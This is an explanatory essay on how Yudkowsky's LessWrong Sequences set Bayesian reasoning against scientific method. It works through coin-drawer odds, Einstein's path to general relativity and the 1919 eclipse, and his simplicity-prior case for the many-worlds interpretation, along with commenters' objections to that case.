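# Bayes over science in the LessWrong Sequences, and the many-worlds example

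## What are the Sequences, and what must a reader know about Bayes and quantum measurement?

The Sequences are several hundred essays on how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote them between 2006 and 2009, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on its offshoot LessWrong. In essays from the spring of 2008, he argued that a careful reasoner can sometimes reach a confident conclusion before there is an experiment to settle the matter. His main example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the world. Yudkowsky's main concern, then and since, has been the danger of artificial intelligence, and critics cite the many-worlds example as a sample of the armchair overconfidence they find in his warnings about AI. Defenders have answered them.

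Bensinger writes in *Original Sequences*, an index to the essays, that they are called the Sequences because about half of the posts belonged to series linked by theme. The four core sequences dealt with evidence and belief, explanations that explain nothing, changing one's mind, and reductionism (the view that large things are nothing more than their parts). Others covered evolution, language, ethics and what a good future might contain. The 2015 ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* collects an edited selection of the essays.

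Yudkowsky was self-taught. He worked at the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013), a small non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Readers have disagreed for years about his background. In the comments on *Why Quantum?* (2008), the essay that closes the physics series, one admirer sees it as a point in his favour that he skipped traditional academia. A much later commenter, with some graduate coursework in physics, calls his understanding of physics amateurish. Another replies that many people with graduate training have checked the series and found no significant factual errors.

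That series began on 9 April 2008 with a post titled "Quantum Explanations" and ran to more than fifty essays in about two months. In his guide to it, *The Quantum Physics Sequence*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he wanted to teach the physics as normal rather than mysterious, to show that many-worlds wins on the existing evidence, and to draw lessons about the difference between scientific method and probability theory. In *Quantum Physics Revealed As Non-Mysterious* (2008), a shorter index for newcomers, he promised some algebra and no calculus. He took a realist line throughout, treating the equations as a description of something that really exists. He warned readers that not all physicists agree, and that he would hold back the non-realist views until later because he thought them a major source of confusion. Newcomers who learned the subject from him therefore met one side of a live dispute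 first. He also labelled one part of the series, on the idea that physics can do without time, as speculative.

### Odds and bits

Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing one's mind by the right amount. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis is relative to another before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The posterior odds are the odds a reasoner should hold after seeing the evidence.

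Suppose a drawer holds nine fair coins and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin at random, so the odds that it is the two-headed one are 1 to 9. They toss it and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds become 2 to 9. After five heads in a row the odds are 32 to 9, a probability of about 78 per cent. After ten they are 1,024 to 9, just over 99 per cent. A single tail would reduce the odds to zero, since a two-headed coin cannot land tails.

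Each head doubled the odds, and evidence that doubles the odds is one bit. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a result eight times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other is three bits of evidence. Bits are convenient because they can be added instead of multiplying the odds. Starting odds of 1 to 9 are about 3.2 bits short of even, so four heads are enough to make the trick coin more likely than not. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million needs about twenty bits to reach even odds.

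A result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no bits of evidence, however expensive the experiment was. The odds then stay at their prior value, which Bayes' theorem does not supply. In the drawer example, the prior odds came from the drawer's contents. Theories of physics have no comparable source of prior odds, so Yudkowsky relied on a simplicity prior, a rule that gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest exact description is.

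He also insisted that a probability is a fact about the person who holds it. The coin on the table is already either fair or two-headed, and the 78 per cent describes somebody's information about it. It is much less clear what the probabilities describe in quantum mechanics.

### One measurement, step by step

Silver atoms have a property called spin. When one passes through a suitable magnet, it swerves either up or down, never by an amount in between. If the magnet is on its side, the atom swerves left or right instead.

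Quantum mechanics describes the state of a system with a mathematical object, the wave function. For the spin of one atom this comes to two numbers, an amplitude for up and an amplitude for down. An atom that has just left the sideways magnet on the right has equal amplitudes for both:

(1/√2) up + (1/√2) down

This is a superposition. When atoms in this state pass through a second sideways magnet, they all go right again, whereas a batch made half of up atoms and half of down atoms would split evenly between left and right. So we can't treat each atom as really up or really down with nobody knowing which, as we can with the coin. The two parts of the superposition act together to produce the result, an effect physicists call interference. *The minimalism of many worlds* (Wallace, 2025) makes the same point with a beam of particles that splits along two paths and then recombines in front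 of two detectors. Each detector fires half the time when either path is blocked, but one detector can fire every time when both are open and the apparatus is properly tuned. That could not happen if each particle simply took one path or the other.

Now let the atom meet a detector that registers up or down. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how wave functions change over time, is linear: one can work out what happens to each part of a superposition separately and add the results. A working detector that meets an up atom ends up reading UP, and one that meets a down atom ends up reading DOWN. So an atom in the superposition must lead to this:

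(1/√2) [atom up, detector reads UP] + (1/√2) [atom down, detector reads DOWN]

The atom and the detector are now entangled, which means that they share a single wave function and no longer have separate ones.

The detector sits in a room. Air molecules bounce off its pointer and light reflects from it, and they do so differently depending on where the pointer is. Within a tiny fraction of a second a vast number of particles carry some trace of the reading. This is decoherence, and a small formula shows its effect. Let *r* measure how alike the rest of the world is in the two parts of the wave function, from 1 (identical) to 0 (fully distinguishable). In this simple case the chance that the atom would go right at a sideways magnet is

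(1 + *r*) / 2

If an atom has not interacted with anything, *r* is 1 and the atom always goes right. Once the surroundings hold a clear record of up or down, *r* is practically 0 and the chance of going right falls to one half, just as if the atom had been up or down all along. An experimenter could in principle undo the interaction and restore the interference if the record were in a single particle, but nobody can do so once the record has spread through the air and light in the room.

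Big objects decohere fastest. Wallace's extreme case is Jupiter. The particles of the solar wind very rapidly become correlated with its position, but the planet loses only an infinitesimal fraction of its energy to them, so it keeps moving as a planet ordinarily would, with no visible interference.

A person who looks at the detector is made of atoms too, and the same equation applies to her. She joins the superposition: in one part she sees UP, in the other she sees DOWN. In neither does she see a blur of the two. (Yudkowsky's guide uses a sensor that reads LEFT or RIGHT, and remarks that nobody ever sees "LIGFT".)

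None of these steps removes either part from the wave function. Decoherence only stops the parts from interfering with one another. The Schrödinger equation yields both outcomes, but the person in the laboratory sees one, and this conflict is called the measurement problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), the equation by itself does not explain why people experience definite results.

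Physicists use the wave function to make predictions through the Born rule: the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. The square of 1/√2 is 1/2, so up and down each occur half the time. With amplitudes of √(1/3) and √(2/3), the probabilities are one third and two thirds. Experiments match these squared values, rather than the one half each that counting the two outcomes would give. Why nature follows this rule is a hard question, which Yudkowsky called "the last serious mysterious question left in quantum physics".

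### The rival interpretations

An interpretation of quantum mechanics is, for the most part, an answer to the measurement problem. Five of them matter here.

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed many-worlds in 1957. In this interpretation, the wave function never collapses, both parts of the superposition are equally real, and the observer who sees UP has a counterpart who sees DOWN. Wallace, a philosopher of physics who favours this view, stresses that the worlds follow from the equation once decoherence has occurred and are not an extra assumption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, agrees that the other branches come out of the calculation, but holds that current physics cannot settle whether anything makes them real.

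The Copenhagen interpretation is named after the city of Niels Bohr, who shaped it with Werner Heisenberg in the 1920s. In the textbook version, the wave function collapses at measurement, meaning that it jumps to one of its parts and the other disappears. But the label covers several views, which disagree about what that jump is. Some people take it as a physical event. Bohr instead held that one must describe the measuring apparatus in the language of classical physics, so the detector never enters the wave function as it did above. On another reading, which Wallace treats as part of a "lab view" descended from Bohr and Heisenberg, the quantum state expresses the experimenter's partial knowledge, and collapse is only the change in that knowledge when a result comes in. Similarly, when the coin lands tails, the odds that it has two heads drop to zero at once, but nothing has happened to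 the metal. Even John von Neumann, whose account of measurement is the standard source for collapse, may have held this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reading on which his wave function summarises information about the results of measurements.

Yudkowsky's guide describes collapse as a supposed law of physics by which parts of the wave function spontaneously vanish. That is a fair description of physical collapse, but not of the view that collapse is only a change in the experimenter's description of the system. An objection to the physical process does not by itself count against that view.

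Objective collapse theories give a precise account of collapse as a physical process. They alter the Schrödinger equation, usually by adding a small random term, so that a single atom can stay in superposition almost indefinitely while anything as large as a pointer settles into one position almost at once. This change makes some of their predictions slightly different from those of standard quantum mechanics.

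Bohmian mechanics keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds particles that have definite positions at all times and are guided by the wave function. The detector reads UP because its particles are in the positions that make up that reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the link between theory and experience very simple. The drawback is that the dynamics are nonlocal, so the motion of one particle can depend instantly on others far away.

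QBism, originally short for quantum Bayesianism, treats the wave function as one person's degrees of belief about what they will experience next. Measurement is then a starting point that the theory doesn't need to explain. The view grew out of work by Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, and it is a little awkward for anyone who presents many-worlds as the Bayesian's choice. A commenter made this point to Yudkowsky at the time, saying that these were the three most radical Bayesians he knew of and that all of them rejected many-worlds.

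People who want quantum theory to describe reality itself have mostly chosen many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics or objective collapse. *How Quantum Theory Helps us Explain*, a paper in the philosophy of physics, notes that they still don't agree on one. Counting the bits of evidence shows why agreement is hard. Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both aim to reproduce the Born rule's frequencies in every experiment that a laboratory can now run. To the extent that they succeed, each result has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them and leaves their prior odds unchanged. Experiments can yield bits of evidence only when they test objective collapse theories against the other two.

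### Why was he writing about physics?

By May 2008 the series had been running for a month, and some readers who knew Yudkowsky as someone who worried about AI were puzzled. Several people, including Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, asked him the question that opens *The Dilemma* (2008): "You are writing a lot about physics recently. Why?" Yudkowsky replied that he had more than one reason. He named one, that physics offers unusually clear-cut issues, and invited readers to guess the rest. One of the people who had asked commented under the essay that this partly answered the question, but that the connection to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what a human mind can) "isn't yet obvious to me".

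## How could a reasoner be right before the experiment is done?

Part of the connection was a general claim that scientists can follow their own rules correctly and still lag behind the evidence. *Science and Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2017) later grouped the ten essays from May 2008 that make this case. Yudkowsky capitalized "Science" when he meant the ideal set of rules rather than what working scientists do, and most of his complaints are about the rules.

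### Rules for people who can't trust themselves

In 2007 Yudkowsky had already distinguished rational evidence from the kinds that courts and scientists accept. Rational evidence is anything that ought to change your mind. Hearsay qualifies, but a court that admitted it would invite abuse. Scientists require results that anyone can reproduce because they want a shared body of especially reliable beliefs. These rules make sense for courts and journals, but someone who applies them to every private opinion ignores evidence that ought to affect those opinions.

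In *Science Doesn’t Trust Your Rationality*, Yudkowsky explains this high bar as a choice of institutional design. The founders of modern science had rejected Aristotle's armchair reasoning and could easily have replaced it with their own, but they decided to trust nobody, themselves included. Scientists get attached to their theories and nobody knows how to train them out of it, so the rules make use of the attachment. To win, a scientist has to make a new prediction and test it by experiment, at the risk of being wrong, and others have to be able to replicate the result.

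The price is delay. Rules like these make no allowance for someone who has weighed the existing evidence correctly and can see which way it points. In *Faster Than Science* Yudkowsky adds that scientists also change their minds for bad reasons, such as what their colleagues think, and that each such shift takes extra evidence to reverse. He quotes Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. (A commenter thought that the histories of relativity, quantum mechanics and plate tectonics falsify the remark.)

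Another commenter raised a more serious objection, to Yudkowsky's example of a robot-controlled Ouija board that turned the digits of pi into hypotheses. Yudkowsky had said that under the rules of Science, a hypothesis from this source would be as good as any other if it kept passing its tests. The commenter replied that nobody would fund it. Funders and colleagues judge how plausible an idea is before anyone tests it, which is why physicists took relativity seriously early on and mostly ignore experiments on cold fusion. If that is right, the scientific community already does a rough version of the Bayesian calculation, and a careful individual has less of an advantage over it than Yudkowsky suggests.

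Yudkowsky also claims that the rules of science are too lax, which critics often leave out. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, he describes a "stupid theory" he held at eighteen. He had made sure it had experimental consequences (he expected tiny tubes inside nerve cells to support coherent quantum states), and he said he wanted to test it. He had done everything he thought a good scientist had to do. In *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls realising at twenty-three that he could have wasted ten years on the theory without breaking a rule, so long as he admitted at the end that it was wrong.

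Bayes' theorem is stricter than the rules of science. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million and there is no evidence for it, a reasoner should still assign it one in a million, even after sincerely offering to test it. Both of Yudkowsky's complaints are about untested ideas. The rules of science give little guidance on how much to believe them, and he wants a number, which will sometimes be much higher than scientists would allow and usually much lower than the idea's inventor would like.

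Yudkowsky warned that Bayesian reasoning is not a safe replacement for science. It is harder to use, nobody can apply the formal mathematics exactly, and you don't know what your own priors are, "let alone if they're any good". He deliberately left in the essay a flaw he had found in its reasoning, so that readers would not feel safe following him. But he also thought that people begin to reason well only after they lose trust in the sanity of those around them. Robin Hanson, the economist whose blog carried the essays, replied that both the most rational and the most irrational people tend to have had this experience. This is a problem for anyone hoping to reach the right answer before the experts, because cranks also feel ahead of the experts.

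### Counting the bits

The argument that a reasoner can be right before the experiment is done depends on a calculation of how much evidence is needed. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts with a lottery of about 131 million combinations and a box that always beeps for the winning combination, but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. One box provides two bits of evidence, and ten independent boxes provide twenty. A losing combination makes all ten boxes beep only about once in a million times, but there are 131 million losing combinations, so about 125 of them will pass as well, and the first one found to pass is probably a loser.

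In *Einstein’s Arrogance* he applies the same reasoning to scientific theories. Suppose there are 100 million candidates for the law of gravity, all equally probable at the start, and exactly one is right. The odds on the right one are 1 to 99,999,999, and each bit of evidence doubles them:

| Evidence | Odds on the right theory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 to 95 | 1% |
| 27 bits | about 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
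| 34 bits | about 170 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 37 bits | about 1,400 to 1 | 99.9% |

The first 27 bits of evidence raise the right theory from one candidate among many to slightly better than even odds. Ten more bits multiply those odds by 1,024, to more than 1,000 to 1. So nearly three quarters of the evidence goes into finding the theory, and the rest into becoming sure of it. The first share is even larger in the example in *Faster Than Science*, where 32 bits can specify about four billion equations. It takes about 29 bits of evidence to raise one of them to a probability of 10 per cent, and only about six more to raise it from there to 90 per cent.

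In November 1915, Einstein arrived at the final equations of general relativity, his theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. If he had good reason to single them out, he already had the roughly 27 bits of evidence needed to do so. Yudkowsky argues that it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had enough evidence to pick the theory but too little to be confident of it, like an imagined physicist who happens to have collected 29.5 bits for a theory that takes 29.3 to locate. Since human brains also waste a lot of evidence, Einstein had probably seen far more than a perfect reasoner would have needed.

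Yudkowsky uses this to defend a famous remark by Einstein. Asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had gone against general relativity, Einstein answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." If he was entitled to odds of 1,000 to 1 and the eclipse had favoured Newton by three bits, he should still have believed his own theory at 125 to 1. Yudkowsky says a journalist asked the question, but the story comes from a student, Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider. She remembered Einstein saying it after he had shown her the telegram with the favourable result, which makes the remark a weaker example of boldness.

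### What Einstein had to go on

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein got most of his 27 bits of evidence from the other laws of physics. The planets offered only one real clue. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1905, Einstein's special relativity had rebuilt mechanics so that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and he wanted something similar for acceleration. He also knew that the mass that makes a body hard to push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on. The new theory had to fit special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Each of these requirements eliminates many candidates and rests on experiments that other people had already done, which is why Yudkowsky describes Einstein, even in his armchair, as "still data-driven".

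This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it is hard to quantify. One commenter, Tom McCabe, argued that once you decide to describe gravity as curvature, the requirements leave only one sensible equation. Another replied that the bits of evidence must have gone into that decision, which was far from obvious. A third pointed out that physicists have since written many rival equations within the same mathematics, and that Einstein's own first attempt failed. Yudkowsky told McCabe that he was overlooking the work it took to narrow the search. None of them could say how many candidates there had been. The figure of 100 million is only illustrative, so the calculation cannot establish how much evidence Einstein had.

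The essay also gets some of the history wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein completed his armchair reasoning without making any mistake that needed further experimental evidence to correct. Aaronson corrected him in the comments. Einstein had wanted laws that take the same form in every coordinate system, but in 1913 he talked himself out of this and settled for other equations, which were wrong. He kept them until 1915, and according to Aaronson, one of the main reasons Einstein gave them up was that they made Mercury's extra motion too small by a factor of about two. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and added that Einstein "wasn't even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence", but the original claim is still in the essay.

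I think the detour weakens the argument more than that exchange suggests. In 1914 Einstein believed a wrong theory that he had reached by the same kind of reasoning, from many of the same principles. Anyone who credited him with 27 bits of evidence because he had arrived at a theory would have been mistaken, and Einstein himself could not have told that he lacked them. He later corrected the theory, and the final equations gave the 43 seconds with nothing left to adjust. If a wrong theory were equally likely to give any whole number from 0 to 99, that match alone would provide more than six bits.

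The eclipse test also nearly proved Einstein wrong. When he first calculated the bending of starlight by the Sun in 1911, he left out the curvature of space and got half the figure he later predicted. A good measurement in the next few years would have contradicted him, but a commenter on *Einstein's Speed* notes that bad luck stopped every expedition that might have checked the smaller figure, including one stopped by the outbreak of war in 1914.

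By 1919 Einstein had correctly predicted from general relativity that light grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc. Newtonian gravity, if it acts on light at all, gives about 0.87. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington photographed that year's eclipse from the island of Príncipe, and a second team did so from Sobral in Brazil. The Príncipe plates gave 1.61, with a quoted error of 0.30, and the best Sobral plates gave 1.98, with a quoted error of 0.12. Another telescope at Sobral had lost its focus, and the astronomers set aside its plates, which gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian value.

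Yudkowsky remarks that the measurement was too imprecise to be reliable and favoured Einstein "essentially by luck", which seems too harsh. The Príncipe figure alone provides between two and four bits of evidence, depending on how one reads the quoted error, and the good Sobral plates provide more. When astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the discarded plates in 1979, they got about 1.55. Still, one telescope lost focus during the eclipse, which is a good reason to doubt the quoted errors. Much of the case for general relativity in 1919 rested on Mercury's orbit and the older physics that the theory had to fit, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument requires.

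### Choosing the winner afterwards

Hanson objected in a comment on *Einstein's Arrogance* that most theorists wrongly think they have the right theory, so perhaps Einstein was just "a lucky draw from the same process".

A reasoner could be right by luck if enough people are trying. Suppose physicists have 17 bits of evidence, ten short of what they need to single out one theory in 100 million. About 760 theories are left. If 760 physicists each champion a different one, one of them will be right and end up in the history books, even though his evidence justified a confidence of only about 1 in 760. So Yudkowsky went too far when he wrote that Einstein couldn't have got the equations right without enough evidence to single them out.

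Yudkowsky replied that this was why he had picked Einstein, who had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity. He added that even a remote chance of success takes a lot of evidence. His reply has some force, because two independent guesses, each with a 1 in 760 chance, would both succeed only about once in 580,000 attempts, and there were fewer physicists than that. But the two successes were not independent. General relativity grew out of special relativity, and much the same convictions guided both, so a physicist whose convictions happened to be right could succeed twice.

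An earlier success doesn't guarantee much either. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later discovered the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and attributed it to another unseen planet, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for this planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades, but it does not exist.

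One reader tried to use Bayes' theorem to settle whether Einstein had sufficient evidence. The reader assumed that one theorist in a thousand has sufficient evidence, that such a theorist is right 95 per cent of the time, and that anyone else has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right. On those figures, given that Einstein was right, the probability that he had sufficient evidence is more than 99.9 per cent. But the last assumption treats all other theorists as having no evidence. If each of them has 17 bits of evidence, the probability drops to about 42 per cent.

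Einstein's record also includes his later failures. He spent most of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, relying on mathematical elegance as he had before, and did not find one. He also expected a deeper theory to replace quantum mechanics, one in which distant particles have definite properties of their own. Under the usual assumptions, experiments on entangled particles since the 1970s have ruled out that kind of theory. A commenter on *Einstein's Speed* defends him by saying that the unified theory was out of reach without physics that others developed only in the 1940s, which excuses his failure to find it but not his confidence.

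Yudkowsky scores some of this differently. He counts Einstein's complaint that God does not play dice as a victory, which makes sense if many-worlds is true, since the wave function then evolves without any element of chance. But the essays use Einstein to make confidence in many-worlds look reasonable, so they can't also use many-worlds to improve Einstein's record. He is generous about the cosmological constant as well. Einstein added this term to his equations in 1917 to keep the universe from expanding or contracting, and dropped it after astronomers found that the universe expands. They revived it in the late 1990s to explain why the expansion is speeding up. Yudkowsky declines to criticise him because the constant "later turned out to be real". Einstein had introduced it for the wrong reason, though, and the argument from bits is supposed to make right answers of that sort unlikely.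 (A single extra term is admittedly a small thing to guess.)

Yudkowsky makes much of this objection himself in *Einstein's Speed*. He warns of a "priority bias" in which history records whoever got to the truth first on the least evidence, making armchair reasoning look more reliable than it is. He tells readers never to forget the famous cases in which it failed, to rely on it only when experiments are too costly or dangerous, and to practise on questions where they will later find out whether they were right. He still thinks Einstein won too often for chance to explain it, and he is probably correct about Einstein. For anyone else, we would need to know how often people who reason this way turn out to be right. A commenter asked for that percentage, suggesting Marx and Freud as two who had tried without much success, but nobody in the thread could supply it.

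### If the right theory is not on the list

Le Verrier was choosing among unseen bodies that might be pulling on Mercury, but the fault lay in Newton's law, so the right explanation was not among his candidates. The calculation for Einstein rules out this kind of error from the start, because it begins with 100 million theories, one of which is right.

Commenters under both of the 2007 essays objected that the number of possible theories is infinite, so no amount of evidence could pick one out. A simplicity prior resolves this version of the objection by assigning probabilities that shrink fast enough to add up to one over an infinite list, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on does. The evidence a theory needs then depends on the length of its description, not on how many rivals it has. Yudkowsky had made much the same point when he wrote that finding a hypothesis takes evidence roughly equal to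 its complexity.

That doesn't help when the truth is missing from the list. Suppose someone has secretly added a bent coin to the drawer, one that lands heads nine times in ten. If the bent coin comes out, there is about a 35 per cent chance that it will land heads ten times in a row. After ten heads, a reasoner who has considered only fair and two-headed coins will be 99 per cent sure that it has two heads, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

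Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Yudkowsky mentions in *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, leaves out no theory that a computer could run. It considers every possible program and gives the shorter ones more weight, but nobody can carry it out. A human physicist considers a handful of theories and has to reserve some probability for those that nobody has thought of. There is no formula for how much to reserve, and evidence cannot adjust the amount in the usual way, because a theory that nobody has thought of makes no predictions to compare with the result.

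## Why did Yudkowsky choose many-worlds, and how does his argument run?

In *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted a cleaner case than Einstein's of someone accepting a theory before experiments confirmed it. Einstein is an awkward example because nobody knows how many theories he had to choose among, and experiments eventually confirmed his choice.

Yudkowsky chose many-worlds partly because nobody disputes the evidence, since it predicts the same results as textbook quantum mechanics in every experiment done so far. He also thought that in physics two hypotheses could be compared exactly for simplicity, by writing each as a computer program and counting the lines, whereas in health care or economics it might be impossible to say formally which is simplest. And he believed that scientists who followed their own rules would still reach the wrong answer.

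Under those rules, a new theory must make a new prediction. Many-worlds makes none that anyone can readily test, and it implies countless other worlds that nobody can see, so a conscientious physicist will tell its supporters to come back when they have an experiment. Yudkowsky complained that such physicists "aren't disobeying the rules of Science". He asked readers to imagine viewing the question through two pairs of goggles. Many-worlds looks like science fiction through the Science goggles, but through the Bayes goggles, the simplest equations that fit the evidence contain no exception for human-sized objects, and there is no reason to look for one.

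Yudkowsky didn't think that teaching scientists more probability theory would solve this. The rule that only experiments count exists to stop people from adding angels to their theories because they find angels elegant. His cautionary example was Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners and also helped a project to test the Torah for hidden prophecies. The project did not confirm any. Yudkowsky didn't want even Aumann to feel free to forget about experiments, so he left readers with what he called "a nice, sharp dilemma between rejecting the scientific method, or embracing insanity".

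In the comments on *The Dilemma*, one of the people whose question had prompted the essay called this "a bit excessive" and proposed a milder claim that is much easier to defend, namely that many-worlds is a better explanation than Copenhagen if simplicity means the length of the shortest description.

Yudkowsky gave a longer list of purposes three weeks later, in the essay that closes the physics series. He thought teachers explained quantum mechanics terribly and some physicists misused Occam's razor, and he wanted to end old arguments about whether an exact copy of a person would be the same person. He also had AI in mind. He considered many-worlds an easy problem compared with those in AI, which he described as about a hundred times less clear-cut. If many scientists got the easy one wrong, people working on AI would have to reason much better than the average scientist.

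Yudkowsky also wanted to show that he had reasons for his strong opinions, and from the start he picked many-worlds as the case in which his reasoning would be easiest to check. He said that he would not always have time to write two months of essays, and that he might ask readers to trust him if their lives were at stake. A commenter raised the possibility of adverse selection, in which the claims he asked people to take on trust would be the ones with the weakest support.

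### The argument in steps

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci did try to check it. On his blog, Rationally Speaking (2010), he complained that he had expected *The Dilemma* to argue that Bayesian reasoning is opposed to scientific practice, and had found a passionate defence of many-worlds instead. This is a reasonable complaint about a single essay. Yudkowsky had made most of his case in the essays of the previous week, especially *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*. Put together, it goes like this:

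1. Experiments have established superposition for small systems such as photons, electrons and atoms, and the Schrödinger equation predicts their behaviour very precisely.
2. Large objects consist of small ones. If the same equation applies to them, a measurement leaves separate branches with a definite result in each.
3. To end up with only one result, a physicist has to add a law that removes the other branches. This is collapse.
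4. An extra law makes the description of the theory longer, and a simplicity prior gives longer descriptions less probability.
5. No experiment has separated the theory with collapse from the theory without it, so the odds stay where the prior put them.
6. The theory without collapse is therefore more probable, and one should believe it now instead of waiting for an experiment.

Yudkowsky admits that nobody can check the second step directly. Chemistry and lasers work as the equation predicts, but no one can measure the wave function of a human being. A critic can always propose a departure from the equation, perhaps in the twentieth decimal place, that is too small to notice in single atoms but adds up to an important effect in large objects.

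He answers that one could propose any number of new laws whose effects appear only in the twentieth decimal place, and nobody has a reason to pick this one. He compares picking it to a well-known puzzle in philosophy. Every emerald examined before 2020 was green, but it was also "grue", a made-up word for things that look green before 2020 and blue afterwards. Nobody concludes that emeralds are grue. Yudkowsky thinks it would be just as odd to conclude that electrons obey the usual equation except when they belong to an entangled system heavier than one gram.

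Yudkowsky suspects that people consider this exception only because they already believe in a single world. He compares it to asking whether an undiscovered law puts the Earth at the centre of the universe after all. Other supporters of many-worlds also compare it to Copernican astronomy. In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson mentions the physicist David Deutsch as one of them and disagrees with the comparison.

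### What would a collapse law cost?

Yudkowsky takes his simplicity prior from Solomonoff induction. In *Decoherence is Simple*, he gives the formula for the probability of a program before any evidence comes in, where *L* is the length of the program in bits:

prior probability = 2^(−*L*)

Each additional bit halves the probability. Suppose that the shortest program for quantum mechanics without collapse is *L* bits long, and that a collapse law adds 20 bits. The prior odds in favour of the theory without collapse are then

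2^(−*L*) / 2^(−(*L* + 20)) = 2^20 = 1,048,576 to 1

Nobody knows the length *L*, but it cancels out. The odds are still about a million to one after a century of experiments that both theories predict equally well.

The 20 bits are only an illustration. Yudkowsky said that one could write out the two programs and compare them, but neither he nor anyone else has measured the difference. The result depends heavily on what it is:

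| Bits added by the collapse law | Odds against collapse | Probability of collapse, if these are the only two theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |

Twenty bits is only two and a half characters of English text, which computers normally store at eight bits per character. If the collapse law took a line of forty characters that could not be compressed, it would add 320 bits, and the odds against it would be a number with 97 digits.

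This helps explain why Yudkowsky sounds so sure. Someone who accepts the simplicity prior and agrees that collapse is an extra law of any real length will end up nearly certain, whatever the exact length. This also makes the calculation a poor guide to how sure one should be. If the conclusion is wrong, the mistake is almost certainly in the assumptions (that this is the right prior and that these are the right two programs), and the million-to-one odds do not include the chance of such a mistake.

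Evidence can still overcome a low prior, as a run of heads does for the two-headed coin. Twenty bits of evidence for collapse would bring odds of a million to one against it to about even. That evidence might come from a large, well-isolated object that failed to show the interference the Schrödinger equation predicts.

### Laws, not worlds

A common reply is that many-worlds is extravagant. It posits an enormous number of extra worlds, which seems to violate Occam's razor, the rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity.

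Yudkowsky answers that Occam's razor should count laws, not objects. Solomonoff induction counts the bits in a program's code, not the memory the program uses when it runs. Many-worlds does not need a list of its worlds, because the equation generates them. He compares this to chemistry, where a gram of hydrogen contains about six hundred billion trillion atoms. Nobody counts that number against atomic theory, but they would if each atom needed its own law.

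He supports this with history. When astronomers first suggested that certain faint smudges in the sky were distant galaxies, others invoked Occam's razor to object to all the extra stars. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a razor that penalised size would often have misled them.

"Laws, not objects" is a slight simplification, as Yudkowsky himself points out. A theory pays for anything it has to specify. If a thermometer reads 22 degrees, one can believe it without saying where each air molecule is, so the huge number of possible arrangements does not count against the reading. But if someone explains a trick shot at billiards by ten particular collisions between ten particular balls, each of those details makes the explanation less probable. Many-worlds needs no special starting state and does not have to single out any branch. (A person who wants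 to predict what she herself will see next does need to know something about which branches she is likely to find herself in.)

Yudkowsky uses the example of a spaceship to address the worry that nobody can observe the other worlds. He introduced it in "Belief in the Implied Invisible", posted the day before the physics series began, and repeats it in *Decoherence is Simple*. A spaceship leaves Earth at nine tenths of the speed of light. Because the universe is expanding, the ship will eventually be so far away that no light from it can ever reach us again. Yudkowsky asks whether the ship still exists at that point.

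Once a ship crosses our horizon, no observation we could make would tell us whether it carries on or vanishes. If Occam's razor counted objects, we should believe that the ship vanishes, since that leaves fewer quarks and electrons in the universe, but hardly anyone believes this. The laws we have tested everywhere else imply that the ship carries on, and to make it vanish we would have to add a new law about things that cross our horizon. Yudkowsky thinks collapse is the same sort of law, because it removes parts of the wave function at about the point where we can no longer detect them.

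The example shows that "nobody can ever observe it" is a bad reason to deny that something exists, but it is less helpful on whether the other branches exist. Everybody agrees that there was a ship, because they watched it leave. But people who think the wave function only summarises what an experimenter knows do not accept that it was ever a thing like a ship, so they are not claiming that anything vanished.

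Yudkowsky says that the objection from extra worlds is simply bad mathematics, like saying that 2 + 2 = 3, and doesn't count even as a weak argument. His claim is well supported if simplicity means the length of a program, but he needs a separate argument that it should mean this. He offers two: researchers who build prediction programs have found that such measures work well, and the rival rule would have failed in cases like the galaxies.

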